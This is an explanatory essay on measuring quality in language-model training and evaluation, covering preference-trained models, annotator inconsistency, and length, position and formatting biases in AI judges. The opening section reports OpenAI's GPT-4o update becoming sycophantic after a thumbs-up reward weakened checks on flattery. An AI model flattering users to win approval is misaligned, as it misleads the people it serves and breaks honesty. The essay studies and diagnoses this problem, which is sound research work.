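According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before release, the results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong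 call".

The trial with users could not have settled whether the model had become too flattering, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people reward flattery in training, other people will probably reward it in a trial. A test of a stated quality, such as whether the model corrects a user's mistaken belief, would have been more likely to reveal the flattery.

User feedback can still reveal problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' reactions after release helped the company recognise its mistake. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users' immediate reactions to an answer and their satisfaction with it a month later are both preferences, but they can favour different models. OpenAI also called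 its explanation an early assessment. It had combined several changes and did not report how much each contributed to the problem.

### What the early summarization studies can tell us

General appeal may be one reason people in several studies from 2022 and 2023 preferred summaries by language models. Goyal and colleagues (2022) reported strong results for GPT-3 on news, and Liu and colleagues found that workers rated GPT-3 highest whether or not they saw the article.

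GPT-3's lead is weak evidence about preference training, though. It is a single model, much larger than its rivals, and it had not been trained on the reference summaries they had learned from. Either difference could have made its summaries more attractive. Its lead over BART, whose summaries had the same average length, was 0.14 points without the article and 0.24 with it. If GPT-3's summaries had been appealing but poor, the lead should have been smaller with the article. The increase is small and may be chance, but it doesn't support an explanation based on appeal alone.

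The other early studies also suggest more than one cause. Faults in the human references probably explain part of the preference for models in the comparison by Pu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues found similarly weak references in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. People also did not always dislike references. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, annotators who gave only an overall score ranked the references third of five, ahead of both Command models. The references came last only among annotators who had also checked for errors.

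General appeal also includes some real quality. Clear wording appeals to readers whatever the topic, and it helps an Eastfield resident understand an instruction to boil water. The rating model separates appeal from the target quality because appeal doesn't depend on the input, not because it has no value. An evaluator therefore can't find a summary's true quality by subtracting everything judges like. The evaluator needs to know whether appeal has risen while the target quality has stayed the same or fallen.

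### Whether annotations express preferences at all

So far, the argument has assumed that people have preferences and that their answers reveal them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question this. Drawing on decades of survey research, they divide annotators' answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What happened | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
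| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view from whatever stood out at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the task or the interface distorted the answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a fairly stable view | Use it for training |

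Random answers mostly average out when a reward model is trained on them, although they make the data less informative. Answers that follow a surface feature bias the model toward that feature. For example, if people with no view on two equally good greetings usually pick the longer one, the model will learn to reward length.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, the same person gave near-identical items scores at least 15 points apart in 20% of pairs. Among 44 cases in which someone had given such different scores to exactly the same exchange, the researchers classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and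 evasive the second. The 57% and 32% figures apply only to inconsistent ratings, not to all annotations.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the rate was 36%. But more than half of those comparisons involved requests that the researchers thought should get different scores. Among requests with the same meaning, people's scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

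Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues see as evidence that inconsistency makes the data too permissive. But high ratings also produce consistency, because the scores of someone who rates nearly every dangerous request above 90 can't vary much. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the limit of the scale.

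Ghafouri and colleagues don't argue for abandoning preference data. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators in this way produces better models. Critics could object that more elaborate statistical models can handle inconsistent annotators, or that full checks cost too much. The researchers reply that no noise model can recover a preference the annotator never had, and that repeating even a small set of items would be informative.

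Consistency checks also cannot detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could answer a repeated question consistently, so the check would reveal nothing wrong. They would be disagreeing because they were answering different questions, although this can look like a difference in values. Defining "helpful" before collecting judgments is easier than working out afterwards what each person meant.

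### A test that could isolate the effect

Singhal and colleagues compared models before and after training but relied on AI judges. Wen and colleagues used people, but every evaluator had the passage, and nobody judged the outputs without it. An evaluator could combine the strengths of both designs for summarization:

1. Take a model immediately before preference training and the same model immediately after it, with no other change in between.
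2. Have both versions summarize the same articles for a stated reader, in 70 to 80 words. Generate several summaries with each and use the first that fits, dropping any article for which either version fails.
3. Run a no-source test on the summaries, without telling judges which version wrote which one. Judges with the article get enough time to read it.
4. Before anyone sees the summaries, have other people list the facts that the reader needs. Checkers then count how many of these each summary contains and how many of its claims the article doesn't support.

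In the earlier example, training raises appeal by 1 point and lowers task quality by 0.4, and the two have equal weight. If judges without the article notice the appeal but assume that both versions cover the article equally well, their ratings rise by 0.5. Judges with the article also notice the loss of quality, so their ratings rise by only 0.3. The difference of −0.2 is the effect of the lower quality (0.5 × −0.4), which the evaluator could not find from either group's ratings alone.

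Real judges may not fit this assumption. People without the article might take confident wording as a sign of good coverage, and people with it might not use it. The count of facts and unsupported claims guards against both problems:

| Ratings without the article | Ratings with the article | Facts and unsupported claims | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise a lot | Rise a little | Worse | Training raised appeal at the expense of quality, and judges partly noticed |
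| Rise a lot | Rise as much | Worse | Judges with the article didn't use it enough |
| Rise a lot | Rise as much | Unchanged | Training mainly raised appeal |
| Rise a little | Rise a lot | Better | Training improved the summaries in ways that only the article reveals |

The test needs a fairly large sample because it compares two differences. Suppose that, in each group, the difference in rating between the two versions varies across articles with a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting a gap of 0.2 points with a power of 0.80 then takes about 390 articles. With 100 articles, the evaluator could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 points or more.

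Matching the lengths also removes any effect that training has through length, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with summaries at each version's usual length and report both results. A third version, trained for the same number of steps on a reward for correct and complete summaries, would show whether the changes come from human preferences or from further training of any kind. Results from one model would reflect only one developer's data and methods, so the evaluator should repeat the test on several models before generalizing.

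## Matching automatic metrics and AI judges to the target

The test just described needs hundreds of articles and several groups of people. Few evaluators can repeat it for every new version of a system, so they usually collect human judgments once and then rely on an automatic metric or an AI judge that agrees with those judgments. The agreement is useful only if the people judged the target quality.

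### One metric checked against several human protocols

Liu and colleagues scored their 12 systems with ten automatic metrics and compared each metric's ranking with the rankings from their four human protocols. Two of the metrics, ROUGE-1 and Lite3Pyramid, gave nearly opposite results. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Lite3Pyramid automates the content-unit method, using language models to take short facts from the reference and estimate whether the summary contains each one.

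| Kendall correlation with | ROUGE-1 | Lite3Pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 0.840 | −0.168 |
| Content units (adjusted for length) | 0.636 | 0.121 |
| Rating with the article | −0.212 | 0.667 |
| Rating without the article | −0.061 | 0.576 |

A correlation of 0.667 means that Lite3Pyramid ranked 55 of the 66 pairs of systems in the same order as the raters who had the article. ROUGE-1 matched those raters on only 26 pairs. A researcher who checked the metrics against these ratings would keep Lite3Pyramid and discard ROUGE-1, but checking them against similarity to the reference would lead to the opposite choice.

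Lite3Pyramid is built on the reference's facts, yet it agrees surprisingly little with people who marked such facts by hand, probably because of length. When Liu and colleagues compared recall scores with the basic content-unit score, which doesn't penalize extra text, Lite3Pyramid reached 0.849 and ROUGE-1 0.788. Lite3Pyramid is therefore a good stand-in for whether a text contains the reference's facts, but a poor one for whether it does so without running long.

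Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should check reference-based metrics against reference-based human judgments. This keeps the comparison fair, but any faults in the references still affect a metric that passes.

A metric can also do well across systems but poorly within articles. Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval, a method that prompts a language model to score summaries. With GPT-4, now an old model, G-Eval's scores had a correlation of 0.779 with content units across systems, about the same as ROUGE-1. Within single articles, the correlation was only 0.274, compared with 0.468 for ROUGE-1.

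### Length and position in AI judges

Unlike ROUGE, an AI judge can take an instruction about what to measure. But most AI judges are preference-trained models and may favour the kinds of text that their training rewarded.

In November 2026, Zarei and colleagues reported a test of four AI judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Four language models summarized 200 recent science articles from The Guardian. Each judge saw an article with two summaries and chose the better one overall, then judged the same pair in the opposite order, for a total of 2,400 comparisons per judge. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

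The researchers then required each summary to be 9% to 11% of the article's length. When asked for this length, the models met it in their first drafts between 7% and 60% of the time, so a program counted the words and sent each failed draft back with its word count until it fit. Once the gap in length was down to about one word, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

Once the summaries no longer differed in length, the judges' choices depended heavily on position. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position after the summaries were swapped, contradicting themselves, in up to 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. They usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Letting them answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion before deciding cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

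Consistency improved, but some of the improvement may come from judges declining to choose, since a judge that always answered "equal" would never disagree with itself. Zarei and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with human ones, so their results don't show which summaries were better, or whether the longer ones were better in some of the comparisons they won.

### Separating length from completeness

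In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to separate padding from useful content. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better, so the right verdict was a tie. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so the longer one was better. Soumik also paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with Markdown formatting such as headers and lists.

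Each score below is the share of verdicts favoring the longer or formatted answer minus the share favoring the other answer. Zero means no preference on balance.

| AI judge | Padded answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut-off one at least 88% of the time. So GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded completeness without rewarding padding. Claude's score of −0.12 suggests a slight penalty for padding, but the difference is only six verdicts in 50 and may be chance.

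A bias towards long answers is therefore common but not universal, and a judge without it can have a different bias. Claude, for example, strongly favoured formatting. People may have good reasons to like formatting, but two annotators who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

Soumik found almost no effect of position, while Zarei and colleagues found large effects, but their tests differed. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, which is an easy case to recognise. Zarei and colleagues had judges choose between summaries that were similar but not identical.

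Judges also differ from one another on real answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) compared four AI judges with researchers' votes on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's citations relative to its opponent's lowered its estimated chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points with the researchers and by 12.8 with Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge. Citations had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, Skywork hardly did, and the researchers showed no significant preference.

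An evaluator therefore can't apply one standard correction to every AI judge. Telling the judge to ignore length may not help either. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompt, at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same.

### When a judge scores the wrong criterion

A judge that receives a criterion may still score something else. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, took 1,000 good texts and edited them in 18 ways, each meant to damage one quality. AI judges scored the originals and the edited versions on 11 criteria, and human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect. These are the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores, on a five-point scale, for three of the edits:

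| Edit | Fluency | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Contradicting the source | 2.80 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Deleting a sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A contradiction lowered the fluency score by 2.80 points, even though it doesn't make a sentence less fluent. The informativeness score fell more than five times as much for spelling mistakes as for a missing sentence. An evaluator who used that score to find summaries that left out information would mostly have found summaries with other faults.

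GPT-4 noticed relevant faults better than GPT-3.5 but was worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Longer definitions of the criteria changed little, and explicitly telling the model to use only the given criterion helped slightly but unreliably. Having the model list the relevant problems before scoring, or check its own evaluation afterwards, didn't solve the problem.

Those models are old, and newer evidence on the halo effect is mixed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how far 12 AI judges' scores for separate traits of student essays moved together beyond what the essays' overall quality would explain. In the comparison planned in advance, the judges showed more halo than the human baseline. On two other sets of essays they typically showed less, with medians of 0.19 and 0.37, against 0.36 to 0.59 for the human raters. The human figures changed a great deal with the method of calculation,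 so it is too early to say that AI judges generally show more halo than people.

Small models may barely use the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced criteria for medical answers with their opposites, which should reverse the verdict. Qwen2.5-7B reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. When the researchers kept the criterion and swapped an answer that met it for one that violated it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of pairs. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so errors in that text may explain some of the failures, but a judge that responds so little to the criterion shouldn't be used to score anything important.

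Asking an AI judge to score each criterion doesn't guarantee that its overall verdict follows from those scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which a judge's criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The unexplained variation may be noise or preferences that the criteria don't mention. An evaluator who wants the criteria to decide the result should calculate the total from the scores instead of asking the judge for one.

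A rubric can raise an AI judge's agreement with experts on one target and lower it on another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with experts on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens. With a rubric, GPT-5.2's agreement with experts rose from 42% to 72% on the structure of scientific surveys but fell from 33% to 20% on their content.

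### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Agreement with people is the usual evidence that an AI judge works. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) objects that a model can match human verdicts by using a *shortcut*, a feature of the text that tends to accompany the quality without being part of it. In one study Pita describes, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the raters treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

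Shared general preferences can produce agreement in the same way. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simple predictors on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers with human votes. The predictors used only surface features of the answers and reproduced 67.4% of the votes, so an AI judge could match about two-thirds of them without considering what the answers say.

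AI judges often agree only modestly with people. *Order in the Evaluation Court*, a January 2026 survey by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, concludes that AI judges are not a direct proxy for people. In the 254 papers that compared the two, the average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the criterion and the measure. They were highest for overall quality, at 0.47 to 0.71, and only a handful of results covered factuality.

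Yang and colleagues also found that papers with AI judges tend to report different automatic metrics from papers with human judges. This is weaker support for the survey's argument than the correlations are, because it may reflect researchers' habits more than differences in judgment. But even a high correlation for overall quality could come partly from shared tastes, so an evaluator with a specific target needs the correlation for that target.

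Pita's remedy is to split a quality into parts, have the model answer a question about each part with a quotation from the text, and combine the answers by a written rule. For the Harbour Street alert, "gives Eastfield residents the instruction they need" could become three questions: does it name Eastfield, does it say to boil the water before drinking, and does it give the Thursday deadline? The alert passes only if all three answers are yes. When the verdict is wrong, the evaluator can see which answer caused the error. The quotations let a person check each answer in seconds, though they don't prove that the model relied on them.

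### The paired-text check

Evaluators can test for shortcuts directly by changing one thing in a text and seeing whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues define two measures:

- *stability* is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same
- *sensitivity* is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

A judge needs both stability and sensitivity. One that gives every text the same verdict has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has a stability of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two measures would give each of them 0.5.

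Chen and colleagues chose a narrow target, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Their relevant edits made a claim broader, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", or more certain, for example by removing "may". Their irrelevant edits changed the format, the level of formality or the order of the clauses. Seven AI judges had an average stability of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.319, so a test of stability alone would have made them look excellent. The judges changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit replaced a word such as "some" with a stronger one such as "all", and 21% of the time when it removed a hedge. These edits were deliberately small, so the judges would probably catch cruder exaggerations more often.

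People have to confirm that each edit does what the evaluator intended. Three annotators compared the two versions in each pair without knowing which had been edited. Their answers ruled out 42 of the 288 relevant pairs and 94 of the 190 irrelevant ones, including every pair in which the edit made the text longer. Some padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. Even after the researchers removed such phrases, annotators disagreed about whether a fuller description changes what a sentence claims. Some of Soumik's padded answers may have had the same problem, so a judge that preferred them may not always have been wrong.

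An evaluator can run the check in six steps:

1. Write the criterion into the prompt, with a definition, examples and a list of what to ignore. Ask about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does to avoid halo effects. Detailed instructions also tend to make scores more consistent across differently worded prompts, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026).
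2. Build pairs of texts that differ only in the criterion.
3. Build pairs that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Include both good and bad texts.
4. Have people who don't know which text is the edited one confirm the pairs, and drop those on which they disagree.
5. Set a pass mark for each measure before running the judge, based on how much error the evaluation can tolerate.
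6. Run the judge on every text separately, and run some texts twice. If the verdict on an unchanged text varies in 4% of repeats, that much instability is noise and not a response to the edit.

An AI judge validated on one criterion needs to be validated again before it is used for another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges agreed fairly well on whether an answer refused a request, but much less on how culturally sensitive the answer was.

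### An example with two judges

Suppose the target is the source fidelity of short public alerts like the one for Harbour Street. The judge sees the article and the alert, and accepts the alert only if the article supports every statement in it. The evaluator starts with 100 accurate alerts and makes a longer version of each. "Eastfield: boil tap water before drinking until at least Thursday evening" becomes "If you live in Eastfield, you should boil your tap water before you drink it until Thursday evening at the earliest." The evaluator then puts one false fact into both versions, for example by changing Thursday to Wednesday. That gives four versions of each alert. These are the numbers that two invented judges accept:

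| Version | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Short, accurate | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Long, accurate | 97 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Short, one false fact | 8 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Long, one false fact | 9 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

Matching up the versions of each alert gives sensitivity and stability:

| Measure | Pass mark | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the accurate version and rejects the false one, short alerts | 85 | 90 | 86 |
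| The same, long alerts | 85 | 90 | 63 |
| Gives short and long versions the same verdict, accurate alerts | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| The same, alerts with a false fact | 90 | 97 | 74 |

Judge P passes and Judge Q fails. Q would have passed if the evaluator had planted errors only in short alerts and lengthened only accurate ones. Lengthening an accurate alert can't reveal a bias towards length in a yes-or-no verdict, because the judge accepts the alert at either length.

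Q's failure could change the result of an evaluation. Suppose one system writes short alerts, 10% of which contain a false fact, and another writes long alerts, 14% of which do. Judge P would reject 12.8% of the first system's alerts (0.10 × 92% + 0.90 × 4%) and 15.3% of the second's, ranking the systems correctly. Judge Q would reject 13.5% and 12.7% respectively, and so would favour the less accurate system.

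Judge P's pass is provisional because it rests on only 100 pairs. A result of 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%, which includes values below the pass mark. A result of 270 out of 300 would narrow the range to about 86% to 93%.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones systems make. The evaluator should therefore have people judge the fidelity of some real alerts, giving them the article and enough time to read it, and compare their verdicts with the AI judge's. Omissions need separate pairs, because AI judges are much worse at noticing what is missing.

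The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the prompt or the judging model changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges of whether answers to questions were accurate. More detailed prompts made the judges up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points, but the judges' accuracy rarely changed much.
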